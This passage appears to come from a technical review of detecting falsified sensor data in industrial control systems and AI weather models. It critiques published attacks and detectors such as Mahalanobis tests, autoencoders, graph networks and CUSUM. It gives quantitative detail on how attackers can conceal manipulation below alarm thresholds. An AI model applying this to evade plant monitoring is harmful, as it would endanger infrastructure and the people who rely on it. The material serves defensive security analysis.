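| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined, as any non-zero value is impossible |

A separate range limit at each position would flag every such attack. It would flag every permitted replacement over roughly the first and last tenth of the wall, but few of those near the middle.

The calculation depends on the formula, which does not quite match the published mean and standard deviation. But Roy and colleagues report that the clean flux values run from about −2.0 to +1.4 in standardised units, or roughly 0 to 21,400 W/m², so the flux falls close to zero somewhere. Their plot of the average attack on S-DeepONet shows a change of about two standard deviations, or some 12,600 W/m², at the end of the wall. If the clean flux there is near zero, a jump of that size would be obvious in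 a plot of the profile.

Attacks on the inlet speed and temperature are much harder to catch. The simulations drew each of these evenly from its operating range, apparently independently of the other and of the peak flux. If so, every combination of in-range values is legitimate, and no test on these 102 inputs can tell a false inlet speed from a true one. To detect a false speed, the plant would need another measurement that depends on the speed, such as a second flow meter or an outlet temperature.

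### How much of the error belongs to the network

Roy and colleagues measured the error from an attack as the difference between the network's predictions for the altered and clean inputs. The calculation does not use the true flow for the altered inputs.

The experiment's rules allow an attacker to change the reported inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s. At the higher speed, the pressure drop along the channel would be 19% larger if it is proportional to speed, and 42% larger if it is proportional to the square of speed. An exact simulation given the false speed would therefore also predict a different flow, so some of the reported error, perhaps much of it, is a correct response to a false reading. Consistent with this, pressure changed most in the successful one-input attacks, by 61% to 73%, while two of the velocity components changed by only 13% to 17%.

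In support of this, Roy and colleagues prove that a network that approximates a physical system accurately enough inherits that system's sensitivity to its inputs, and they attribute the vulnerability to this accuracy. If they are right, the real heat exchanger is sensitive to the same inputs and the network's response to them is not an error, so retraining it would not help.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. In the training data, every pressure lies between 98,450 and 102,380 Pa, so two pressures in that range differ by at most 4%. An error of 61% or more was therefore probably computed on the network's rescaled outputs, which run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a 60% error would be an average difference of up to about 1,200 Pa, nearly a third of the pressure range. Roy and colleagues computed the clean errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on unscaled predictions and against the simulation. Their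 headline comparison, an increase from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, therefore seems to mix two scales as well as two reference points.

### Whether a second network would notice

Roy and colleagues propose running several networks of different designs and comparing them, because an attack built for one might not fool the others. They tested this by feeding successful one-input attacks on each network to the other three.

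Attacks designed against S-DeepONet succeeded on it 83% of the time, but on the other networks only 2% to 6% of the time. If an operator ran S-DeepONet beside another design, most of these attacks would make the two disagree.

The results for the other three networks give little support. Attacks built for NOMAD moved the prediction by more than 30% in 9% of cases on NOMAD itself, 18% on POD-DeepONet and 36% on S-DeepONet. Attacks built for MIMONet and POD-DeepONet also succeeded at least as often on S-DeepONet as on their original target. The success rates on the original targets are low because the transfer test apparently included attacks that had passed only a lower error threshold. Each row may also rest on very few attacks, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/8 for MIMONet, 1/11 for NOMAD and 1/17 for POD-DeepONet.

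The pattern makes sense if most one-input attacks supply a false operating condition. Good models of the same physics should all respond to a false inlet speed in the same way. Comparing different networks can therefore expose a quirk in one of them, but not a false reading that they all respond to correctly. The transfer test also covers only attacks prepared against a single network. An attacker who knew about the comparison could search for inputs that shifted the outputs of all the networks together.

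### A variance test on a weather model

The weather experiment is a clearer case of a model overreacting to tiny changes. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked GenCast, a Google model that takes two successive states of the global atmosphere and predicts the next, 12 hours ahead. Each state comes from data assimilation, which combines measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a short-range forecast to fill in a regular grid. The grid had 65,160 points, and each state contained more than five million values.

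The attacker knows the model's weights, which is realistic because Google has published them, and uses its gradients to find small changes to both input states. For each weather variable, the changes must average zero over the grid. Their standard deviation may not exceed 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual difference between the short-range forecast and the assimilated state. Imgrund and colleagues chose this figure to represent one compromised satellite out of about 100. (Their abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the constraint in the method is on the size of the changes, not on how many values change.)

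The attack targeted forecasts two days ahead for 100 populated places, at a random time in 2022 for each. Noise of about 0.08% was enough on average to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or temperature, meaning a departure from normal in the top 1%. Extreme rain needed less than 0.05%. At the full 0.25%, the attack added an average of 30.7 m/s to the forecast wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to 12 hours of rain. In a separate test on Hurricane Katrina, the attack moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans.

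They then asked whether a defender could notice the extra noise. They modelled each clean value as the true value plus random Gaussian error. An attack adds more random error, which raises the total variance. A chi-square test for variance checks whether a sample's spread is larger than expected. For each attack method, they took the smallest amount of noise that produced an extreme forecast and calculated how often the test would flag it.

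| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM, built for image generators | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker, built for robot controllers | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The same test catches nearly all of some attacks and almost none of others because the older methods are less efficient and need much more noise to reach the same forecast. The detection rate therefore depends largely on how efficient the attack is. The exception for DP-Attacker is temperature, where it needed relatively little noise and escaped the test more than half the time.

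Imgrund and colleagues call these conditions ideal for the defender, and in some ways they are. The calculation assumes that the error variance is constant and known exactly, but it varies with place and weather, and forecasters can only estimate it. The calculation also treats the errors at different grid points as independent, but errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so five million values carry less information than the test assumes. A defender also can't measure the errors directly, because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere.

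In another way the conditions are far from ideal, because the test measures only the total amount of noise, not its pattern. The changes come from an optimiser and are not random. A test that used where the changes occur, or how they line up with the weather, might do better or worse, and this calculation doesn't show which.

The detection rates also come without a false-alarm rate, but the precipitation result puts a bound on it. A test for excess variance flags noisier data at least as often as clean data. If the same setting applied to all three variables, the 0.20% for precipitation therefore means the false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%. The 3.07% for wind is then at least 15 times the rate on clean data, which is some evidence of detection, though weak. If every wind attack added the same amount of noise, relaxing the test to a 5% false-alarm rate would catch at least a quarter of them.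 Relaxing it would help much less if the 3.07% came mainly from a few attacks that needed unusually large noise.

Imgrund and colleagues altered the assimilated grid, but a real attacker would have to alter measurements before assimilation. Forecasters also issue new predictions every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it.

### Detectors that learn from clean weather

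Instead of testing the total noise, a defender can train a detector on historical weather to flag unusual inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) assumes such a defender, whose detector estimates how probable an input is given the clean record. The attack aims to change the cyclone tracks that software extracts from the forecasts of GraphCast, another Google model. The paper also considers an attacker who alters the forecast after GraphCast has produced it, which a detector on the inputs cannot detect.

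Attackers can favour realistic changes when searching for adversarial inputs. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a weather model from NVIDIA, changing only selected variables in a selected region. The changes formed a visible patch on the map without a smoothness penalty but blended into the surrounding weather with one.

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard detectors against an attack designed to be hard to see. Earlier attacks had disturbed the similarity between neighbouring locations and between successive times. The new method splits the input into slow and rapid variations and puts most of the changes into the rapid ones. On a global temperature dataset, it changed the input by about 0.18 °C on average, aiming to shift the forecast at a chosen location by 9 to 10 °C.

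The first detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in clean data and flags inputs that fit them badly. The second, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The third, local outlier factor, flags points whose surroundings are sparser than their neighbours'. All three work on summary statistics of the input's slow and rapid components.

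Deng and colleagues report precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the detection rate over attacked inputs). They do not report false-alarm rates, but these can be calculated from precision and recall if the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs.

| Detector | Detection rate on FABLE | Precision on FABLE | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 7% | 66% | about 4% |
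| Isolation forest | 95% | 65% | about 50% |
| Local outlier factor | 53% | 64% | about 30% |

The results for the other five attacks in the same test imply nearly the same three false-alarm rates, which makes the calculation more credible. However, a different mix of clean and attacked inputs would rescale all of these rates.

The implied false-alarm rates do not support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that detecting such attacks takes a more sophisticated method, such as an isolation forest. On a model that takes a new input every six hours, an isolation forest that flags 95% of attacks and half of all clean inputs would raise about two false alarms a day. PCA would raise about one a week but miss 93% of the attacks. All three detectors flag attacked inputs a little under twice as often as clean ones, so they differ more in their thresholds than in how well they distinguish the two. Comparing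 them properly would require setting all three to the same false-alarm rate.

The detectors easily caught crude attacks. PCA caught 100% of the attacks that added random noise and kept the most useful result, but that noise changed the average value by nearly 20 times as much as FABLE did. PCA caught between 7% and 14% of the attacks that used many steps of optimisation, so FABLE's advantage in stealth was small. FABLE also missed its target forecast by nearly five times as much as ALA, an earlier method that PCA caught 9% of the time.

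### Defences tried since

Imgrund and colleagues suggest running a traditional physics-based forecast whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. The physics-based model would not share GenCast's quirks, but they see two problems. If the attack hides a storm, there is no extreme forecast to trigger the check. If the two forecasts disagree, the AI model may be right, since it sometimes predicts extreme events earlier and more accurately.

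Another approach is to make the model itself less sensitive. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam tried this in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (April 2026) on Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow often used for testing. Their network takes 64 readings along a line, and the attacker adds a smooth bump covering roughly 20 of them.

The defence combines an input denoiser with active learning. The denoiser compresses the 64 readings into 32 numbers and expands them again, which tends to remove patterns that do not look like the training data. Active learning repeatedly attacks the network, runs the physics solver on the altered inputs it finds, and adds the correct solutions to the training set, so the network learns the right answer for an altered input rather than just learning to ignore the alteration. All versions had the same budget of 600 simulations.

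| Training method | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added to the training data | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Input denoising | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The attack error here is the difference from the true solution for the altered input, which fixes the main weakness of the heat-exchanger measurement. By this measure, the undefended network's error rose by a factor of 3.7, compared with 25 to 42 in the heat-exchanger study, although the problem and the attack were also different.

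In the last row, the error under attack (0.83%) is lower than the error on clean inputs (1.21%). The attacker can set the size of the bump to zero, so a search for the worst case should never end with a lower error than the clean input. This suggests that the two figures come from different test inputs, or that the search did not find the worst attack. The experiment also used the same kind of attack for training and testing, only one network design, and a single run of each method. The team calls the results preliminary and lists these limits.

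Even with zero attack error, a network would accurately compute the flow for the false inlet speed rather than the plant's actual inlet speed.

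## Comparing sensors with one another

The false heat fluxes in the heat exchanger and the odd temperatures in Paris both disagreed with other readings taken at the same time. A multivariate test checks for this kind of disagreement. It learns from clean data how the sensors vary together, and it can flag a set of readings even when each value is ordinary on its own.

### The Mahalanobis distance

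Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe have clean readings with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall in exact proportion. Convert both readings to z-scores, z₁ and z₂. With ρ as the correlation, their squared Mahalanobis distance from normal is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is zero, this is the sum of the squared z-scores. For any number of sensors, d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x lists the readings, μ lists their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each sensor varies and how much each pair varies together.

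If the clean readings are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of sensors. For two sensors, 99.9% of clean readings have a d² below 13.8, so a designer might set the limit there.

| Readings, in standard deviations | z-score limit of 3 | Squared distance | Limit of 13.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 and −1.5 | both pass | 90 | flagged |
| +1.5 and +1.5 | both pass | 2.3 | passes |

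The meters track each other closely, so the gap between their z-scores normally has a standard deviation of only 0.32. In the first pair of readings, the z-scores differ by 3, which is about 9.5 of those standard deviations, and 9.5 squared is 90. In the second pair, the gap is zero. The test therefore catches only changes that break the correlation between the meters.

How much this restricts an attacker depends on whether they control one meter or both. An attacker who controls one can move its reading by 1.16 standard deviations before the test flags it, if the other meter reads its mean, compared with 3 under the z-score limit. An attacker who controls both can shift them together by 3.7, more than the z-score limit allows, so the single-sensor limits are worth keeping as well. An attacker who knows the limit can also aim just inside it, as one did on half the turbofan-engine windows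 in *ConfGuard*'s tests.

This sensitivity also makes the Mahalanobis test more prone to false alarms when sensors drift. If one of the two meters drifts by a single standard deviation, a z-score limit of 3 flags about 2% of its readings, but the Mahalanobis test flags more than a third. SWaT's chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 standard deviations.

The limit of 13.8 also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which does not hold for many sensors. A percentile of the scores on clean data is safer. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, use this method for pedestrian counters in Melbourne. To allow a false-alarm rate of α, they sort n clean scores and use the one ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the limit. A rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 clean scores. They also adjust the limit as the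 seasons change.

### Principal-component residuals

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and that inverse does not exist if some sensors exactly determine others. This happens in the heat exchanger, where the peak flux fixes all 100 wall values. Real data would include a little noise, which makes the inverse possible to compute but very sensitive to small errors in the estimated covariances.

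Principal component analysis avoids inverting the covariance matrix. It finds the directions in which clean readings vary most, keeps the first few, and rebuilds each new set of readings from those alone. The detector flags a set of readings when the part that cannot be rebuilt, called the residual, is large. For the two flow meters, the main direction is both rising together, which accounts for 97.5% of the variance. Readings of +1.5 and −1.5 leave a residual 9.5 times its normal standard deviation. Readings of +1.5 and +1.5 leave no residual, and neither would +10 and +10, so the designer has to set a separate limit on how far readings can move along the directions that are kept.

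In the heat exchanger, three directions (inlet speed, inlet temperature and peak flux) are enough to describe the clean data with almost no residual. If an attacker changes one wall value, at least 98% of the squared change ends up in the residual, but changing the inlet speed does not affect the residual.

An experiment on a hydraulic test rig suggests that blind spots of this kind are common. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) summarised each of the rig's 17 channels by five statistics, such as its mean and maximum. Their detector tested only the eight directions in which these 85 numbers vary least. It performed respectably by the usual measures, flagging 3.2% of clean cycles and 82.8% of cycles in which one channel had a random error in its scale or offset.

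They then considered groups of one to four channels and four downstream predictions, the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. For 64.7% of the combinations, an attacker who controlled those channels could change the prediction without changing the residual, at least for small alterations. When the detector tested four directions or fewer, the figure was at least 98.9%. An attacker who can alter the scale and offset of three channels has six quantities to adjust, so four tests can't constrain them all. When the detector tested all 85 directions, it was not completely blind to any combination.

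Not every opening counted in these figures leads to a successful attack, since a change large enough to do harm may still raise an alarm. The figures also depend on which prediction the attacker wants to change. For one pair of sensors, measuring temperature and vibration, the attack designed to leave the least evidence moved the accumulator prediction about 160 times as far as the cooler prediction. The detector was the same in both cases, so its detection rate on random errors is a poor guide to how well it protects a particular prediction.

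### Dilution

Testing every direction at once can miss a large change in one sensor, because the squared distance adds up contributions from all the sensors, including the ordinary noise of those that nobody has touched.

The heat-exchanger study has 102 input channels. If they were independent, the squared distance would average 102 on clean data, and its 99.9% limit would be about 152. A shift of δ standard deviations in one channel adds δ² to the average, so it takes a shift of about 7 standard deviations to raise the average to the limit.

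The table compares this pooled test with tests on smaller groups. The total false-alarm rate is 0.1% per time step in every row, so the limit for each group is stricter when there are more groups. The last column assumes that the channels come in pairs with a correlation of 0.95 and that no pair is split between groups.

| Test | Shift needed in one channel, if all are independent | Shift needed, if channels come in correlated pairs |
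|---|---|---|
| One test on all 102 channels | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 17 groups of six | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 51 pairs | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 102 separate z-tests | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Comparing channels helps only when they are correlated. Tests on small groups of channels then do best, because they use the correlation without adding much unrelated noise. If the channels are independent, a separate z-test on each one does as well as any other method.

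Pooling works better than separate z-tests when an attack changes many sensors slightly. If each of the 102 independent channels shifts by 0.7 standard deviations, the pooled test flags roughly half of the time steps, while the z-tests flag about 1%. A designer can run both kinds of test and split the allowed false alarms between them.

The groups of sensors to compare should follow the plant's layout, for example a tank's level with the flows into and out of it. Each group should also span more than one network segment, so that no single gateway carries all of its readings.

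### Autoencoders and graph models

The methods described so far capture only linear relations. A pump's flow may vary with pressure along a curve, or depend on whether a valve is open. Neural networks can learn such relations from clean data.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. It usually reproduces normal combinations of readings well and others badly, so a detector can use the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) targets one such detector, designed for water networks. That detector averages the squared error over all sensors and raises an alarm if the recent mean of this average exceeds its 99.5th percentile on the training data.

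The averaging again dilutes an error in a single sensor. If the network reproduces 81 of 82 sensors perfectly, the error in the remaining one must be about nine times as large to raise an alarm as it would need to be if all 82 were equally wrong.

Graph models predict each sensor from a few others. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN) learns a list of numbers describing each sensor and links each sensor to those with the most similar lists. It then predicts every sensor's next reading from recent readings, weighting some neighbours more than others. The detector divides each prediction error by that sensor's normal spread of errors and compares the largest result with the threshold. Using the largest result keeps an anomaly in one sensor from being averaged away, but the threshold must be higher to allow for the many sensors.

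Like the two-sensor test, all these models fail to detect an attacker who preserves the correlations they have learned. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues note the same weakness in two other graph detectors.

### How many sensors an attacker needs

The basic results come from two 2019 studies of concealment, in which an attacker who is already disturbing the plant alters the readings sent to the detector to hide the disturbance.

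Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, built a detector for SWaT with a recurrent neural network that predicts each sensor's next reading from the earlier readings of all the sensors. It adds up each sensor's prediction errors over ten time steps and raises an alarm if any total passes a limit. Like Nijsse and colleagues, they excluded the chemical analysers because of drift, which left 12 level, flow and similar sensors. They merged two pairs of back-to-back attacks, which brought the total to 34, and the detector caught 24.

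Their attacker knows the detector completely and can predict how the plant will behave, apart from sensor noise. It hid 23 of the 24 attacks for their whole duration by altering 2.87 of the 12 sensors on average. That average is a little misleading, because ten attacks needed only one altered sensor and seven needed two, while three needed eight, nine and ten respectively. Attacks that had raised alarms on six or more sensors before being hidden required 5.63 altered sensors on average, and the rest required 1.4.

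Altering one sensor's readings can suppress alarms on several sensors because the network uses each reading to predict the others. In one attack on the level gauge LIT-301, four sensors raised alarms, including LIT-301 itself. Zizzo and colleagues altered only the values that the detector received from LIT-301. This changed the network's predictions for the other three sensors, and all four prediction errors fell below their alarm limits.

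When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in all, it caught 29 attacks. The attacker hid 27 of them by altering 3.74 signals on average. Replaying earlier normal readings required altering 10.26 signals on average and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could replay readings from only the level and flow sensors, this method hid just two attacks, because the replayed values disagreed with the true states of the pumps and valves.

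Erba and colleagues tested the autoencoder detector on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 signals, and on 82 sensors from the real WADI testbed. They compared replay with two other ways of hiding an attack, a search and learned concealment. In the search, the attacker has a copy of the detector and adjusts readings until its score falls below the threshold. In learned concealment, the attacker has no access to the detector but trains a separate autoencoder on recorded normal data and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

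The table gives the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged. Without concealment, the detector flagged 60% on BATADAL and 68% on WADI, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on both.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | Search | Learned concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL: all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL: 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| BATADAL: 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| BATADAL: those on one controller | 36% | 34% | 34% |
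| WADI: all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI: 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| WADI: 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| WADI: those on one controller | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old readings from every sensor hides an attack almost perfectly, because the detector sees a genuine past state of the plant. Replaying 25 of 43 sensors makes the attack easier to detect than leaving the readings unaltered, because the old readings are inconsistent with the 18 current ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay does not work for an attacker who controls less than 95% of the sensors. But in their own results, replaying only four sensors cut detection on WADI by about a third, and replay from a single controller worked fairly well on BATADAL, so designers shouldn't rely on replay being easy to detect.

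The search and the learned method worked with far fewer sensors, and four of WADI's 82 were enough to cut detection from 68% to 12%. The rows with a fixed number of sensors favour the attacker, because Erba and colleagues chose the sensors that their attacks had found most useful. The single-controller rows don't give the attacker that advantage, but their results are still bad for the defender.

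A detector that flags only 12% of time steps during attacks may still expose them, since one flag may be enough to alert an operator. Zizzo and colleagues set a stricter standard for evasion by requiring that an attack raise no alarm at all. In a live test on the WADI testbed, though, Erba and colleagues carried out five manipulations, and the detector caught four when they were unconcealed but none when they were concealed. The attacker controlled all the sensors in that test.

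Keeping the detector secret helps only partly. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector of the same design on the same data and replayed the attacks that had succeeded against the first. The second detector missed 18 of the 23 attacks on continuous sensors and 15 of the 27 on the larger set of signals.

### Attacking a protected sensor through its neighbours

In *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) tested whether protecting a sensor also protects a graph model's decision about it. Their attacker cannot alter the target sensor but can alter up to six others, each by at most 10% of its range. The attacker knows the graph but not the detector's parameters, and trains a substitute model to work out which sensors influence the decision most.

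The table shows how often GDN correctly classified the target sensor as normal or abnormal. Fresno is a network of 41 air-quality sensors in California, and the two researchers added artificial anomalies to its data.

| Dataset | No attack | Five sensors altered at random | One sensor, chosen by the attack | Five sensors, chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno | 86% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
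| SWaT | 84% | 73% | 68% | 43% |
| WADI | 90% | 88% | 88% | 68% |

A later version of the network, TopoGDN, held up somewhat better, with 45%, 64% and 74% in the last column.

Most of this drop in score probably comes from false alarms. Only 12% of SWaT's test data is abnormal, so if the measure counts all time steps equally, hiding every anomaly could lower the score by at most 12 points, but it fell by 40. On WADI, 6% of the data is abnormal and the score fell by 22. False alarms are also harmful, because operators who see enough of them stop responding. However, the study is weaker evidence that attacks can be hidden than its headline figures suggest.

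The score also covers only the target sensor, so it does not show whether the altered neighbours raised alarms. That would matter in a plant where any alarm brings a response.

The 10% limit on changes may, however, be too tight. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) argues that such limits come from research on images, where changes have to be invisible to people. An attacker who controls a sensor can report any value the hardware allows. Larger changes might mislead the graph model further, but they would also be easier to catch with a limit on the altered sensor's own readings.

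### Which sensors to protect

Protecting a sensor here means making its readings hard to alter, for example by authenticating its messages or sending them over a separate line. Few plants can afford this for every sensor, so the designer has to choose which ones to protect.

Sensors can be chosen by how strongly the downstream model responds to each input. Roy and colleagues measured how much a small change in each of the 102 inputs moved the predictions of their four networks. For S-DeepONet, the most vulnerable network, the most sensitive inputs were almost exactly those that the attack chose, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was only 0.50 for MIMONet and 0.57 for NOMAD, so the calculation helps predict which inputs an attacker will target but can miss some.

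Chebolu and colleagues tested a similar ranking on the hydraulic rig. In 94 of their 680 cases, each a combination of channels, a prediction and a starting state, an attack could make a failing component look healthy without raising an alarm. Ten checks in random order typically found none of these 94. Ten checks found four when the cases were ranked by how strongly the prediction responded to the channels. A more elaborate ranking that also accounted for what the detector could pick up found four as well, so the simpler ranking is a reasonable place to start.

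The other basis for choosing which sensors to protect is how tightly a protected reading constrains the readings related to it. In the two-meter example, an attacker who controls both meters can shift them by 3.7 standard deviations. If one meter is protected and reads its mean, the attacker can shift the other by only about 1.2. Protecting the second meter as well adds much less. In a crop-yield dataset with five sources, Chebolu and colleagues found that six of the 31 possible combinations of sources gave an attacker a harmful blind spot. Independently verifying the fertiliser figures removed four of these, and verifying the acreage too removed the other two.

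Pump and valve states look like good reference signals in a water plant. They are simple on/off signals, and in the SWaT experiments they revealed nearly every replay that left them unaltered. For a graph detector, Xaviar and Ardakanian's results imply that a critical sensor's most influential neighbours need protection too.

In both 2019 studies, the attacker could send the detector different values from those the controller received. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kravchik and Shabtai in which the same false readings had to deceive the detector and still carry out the attack on the plant. That attacker found no effective method, even with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states. Feeding the detector and the controller from the same point therefore restricts the attacker considerably, at least for attacks that work by misleading the controller.

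Comparing sensors doesn't help with a reading that has no relation to the others, such as the heat exchanger's inlet speed or temperature. Such readings need direct protection, or a second instrument that reports over a separate path.

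## Comparing each reading with a prediction

When a sensor has no useful neighbours, a detector can still compare its reading with a prediction based on its earlier readings and how the plant behaves. If a tank held 800 mm of water a second ago and its pumps are off, it should hold about 800 mm now. The detector tests the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction. Zizzo and colleagues' detector for SWaT made its predictions with a trained neural network. Control engineers usually use a physical model of the plant, which also lets them calculate how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm.

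### Predict, compare, correct

A state estimator is a program that keeps a running estimate of the plant's state, meaning the quantities, such as level, temperature or speed, that determine what the plant does next. It repeats three steps:

1. Predict. Starting from the last estimate, the program calculates what state the plant should be in now, given the commands sent to its pumps and heaters.
2. Compare. It subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one, which gives the residual.
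3. Correct. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. That fraction is the gain.

With a gain of 0.2, a reading 10 mm above the prediction raises the estimated level by 2 mm. A low gain suits a noisy sensor on a predictable plant. The Kalman filter uses the gain that gives the smallest average squared error when the plant is linear and its noise is Gaussian.

For a plant with several sensors, Murguia and Ruths write the three steps as

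x̂(k+1) = F x̂(k) + G u(k) + L r(k), where r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

Here x̂ is the state estimate, u the commands, y the readings and r the residuals. F describes how the state changes from one step to the next, G the effect of the commands, and C how the readings depend on the state. L holds the gains, already multiplied by F because this form corrects the estimate and predicts the next one in a single equation.

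If the model is accurate, residuals avoid two weaknesses of raw readings. A tank level that fills its range evenly never reaches a z-score of 2, but its residual stays within a few millimetres of zero at any level, so a limit of 3 can detect a false reading. Successive residuals are also independent, unlike successive raw readings, so evidence of an attack accumulates quickly. If a worn pump delivers 5% less than the model assumes, the residual becomes biased and alarms start without an attack. As with raw readings, the designer should measure the spread and correlation of the residuals on clean data.

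### Choosing an allowance and a limit

For one sensor, the usual score is the squared residual divided by its clean variance, z = r²/σ². For m sensors it is z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals from zero. The single-step chi-squared test flags any step on which z exceeds a limit α, which the designer sets in the same way as the Mahalanobis limit for raw readings. For one sensor, α = 9 is a limit of three standard deviations.

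CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in 1954, adds the scores up:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum S passes a limit τ, then resets S to zero. At each step, it subtracts an allowance b from the sum to offset ordinary noise. Murguia and Ruths require b to be larger than m, the average score without an attack, because otherwise S would climb to τ even when there is no attack.

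No exact formula gives τ. Murguia and Ruths divide the range from 0 to τ into narrow slices, calculate the probability of moving from each slice to every other in one step, then use these probabilities to find the average number of steps to an alarm. The false-alarm rate is one divided by that number. For a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a target rate of 2%, the limit is 12.3 with an allowance of 3.15 and 4.1 with an allowance of 6. In simulation, the actual rates were 1.96% and 2.02%.

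The allowance matters more than the limit against a patient attacker. An attacker who keeps z at or below b never makes the sum grow, whatever τ is. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, compared CUSUM with the single-step test and with a middle course that adds up the scores over a fixed window. They set all the tests to a 5% false-alarm rate on a three-sensor reactor. The last column below, calculated from their limits, gives the largest steady residual that never raises an alarm, in standard deviations across the three sensors combined. (Their own formula divides by the window length where it should divide by its square root, which understates what the attacker can do.)

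| Test | Limit | Largest steady residual without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 7.81 | 2.8 |
| Sum over 4 steps | 21.03 | 2.3 |
| Sum over 50 steps | 179.58 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM, allowance 3 | 0.86 | 1.7 |

A rate of 5% means a false alarm every 20 steps on average, which is too many for practical use. With one reading a second, reducing this to one false alarm a day would require raising the single-step limit to about 25.6, and the attacker could then hold a residual of 5.1 without triggering an alarm. With CUSUM, the residual the attacker could hold would stay close to 1.7, because the allowance depends on the number of sensors and not on the false-alarm rate.

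The drawback is a higher τ, which delays detection and can let one large jump go undetected. When the sum is at zero, an attacker can inject a score of τ + b in a single step without raising an alarm. The 50-step window has the same weakness and would miss one residual of 13.4 standard deviations after a run of near-zero residuals. It makes sense to run a single-step test alongside either method.

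### How far an undetected attacker can move the estimate

Suppose an estimator has one sensor and a gain of 0.2, and an attacker replaces each reading with the estimator's prediction plus a fixed offset, the largest that raises no alarm. In standard deviations of the clean residual, this offset is 3 for the single-step test and about 1 for a CUSUM with an allowance of 1. At each step, the estimator shifts its estimate by a fifth of the offset in the wrong direction.

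How the error then develops depends on the plant. A tank level or a vehicle's position accumulates changes, so an error in the estimate persists. A heated pipe returns towards its resting temperature, and so do predictions of it, so errors fade. If nine-tenths of any deviation remains after each step, the error stops growing at 6 when each step adds 0.6, or at 2 when each step adds 0.2, because the tenth that fades then equals the error added.

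| | Single-step test, limit 3 | CUSUM, allowance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False residual held by the attacker | 3 | 1 |
| Error added at each step | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Accumulating process, error after 100 steps | 60 | 20 |
| Process that returns to rest, final error | 6 | 2 |

These tests therefore limit how fast the harm grows in a process that accumulates, and how large it gets in one that returns to rest, but they don't prevent it. If a controller is holding the estimate at a set point, the estimate stays there and the real plant moves in the opposite direction, by as much as the attack would otherwise have moved the estimate.

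Suppose a tank gauge reports once a second and its residual has a standard deviation of 2 mm. The single-step test lets an attacker move the false level by 1.2 mm a second, so the attacker could repeat the SWaT attack that lowered a reading by 1 mm a second. CUSUM limits the attacker to 0.4 mm a second, so creating an error of 600 mm takes 25 minutes instead of a little over eight.

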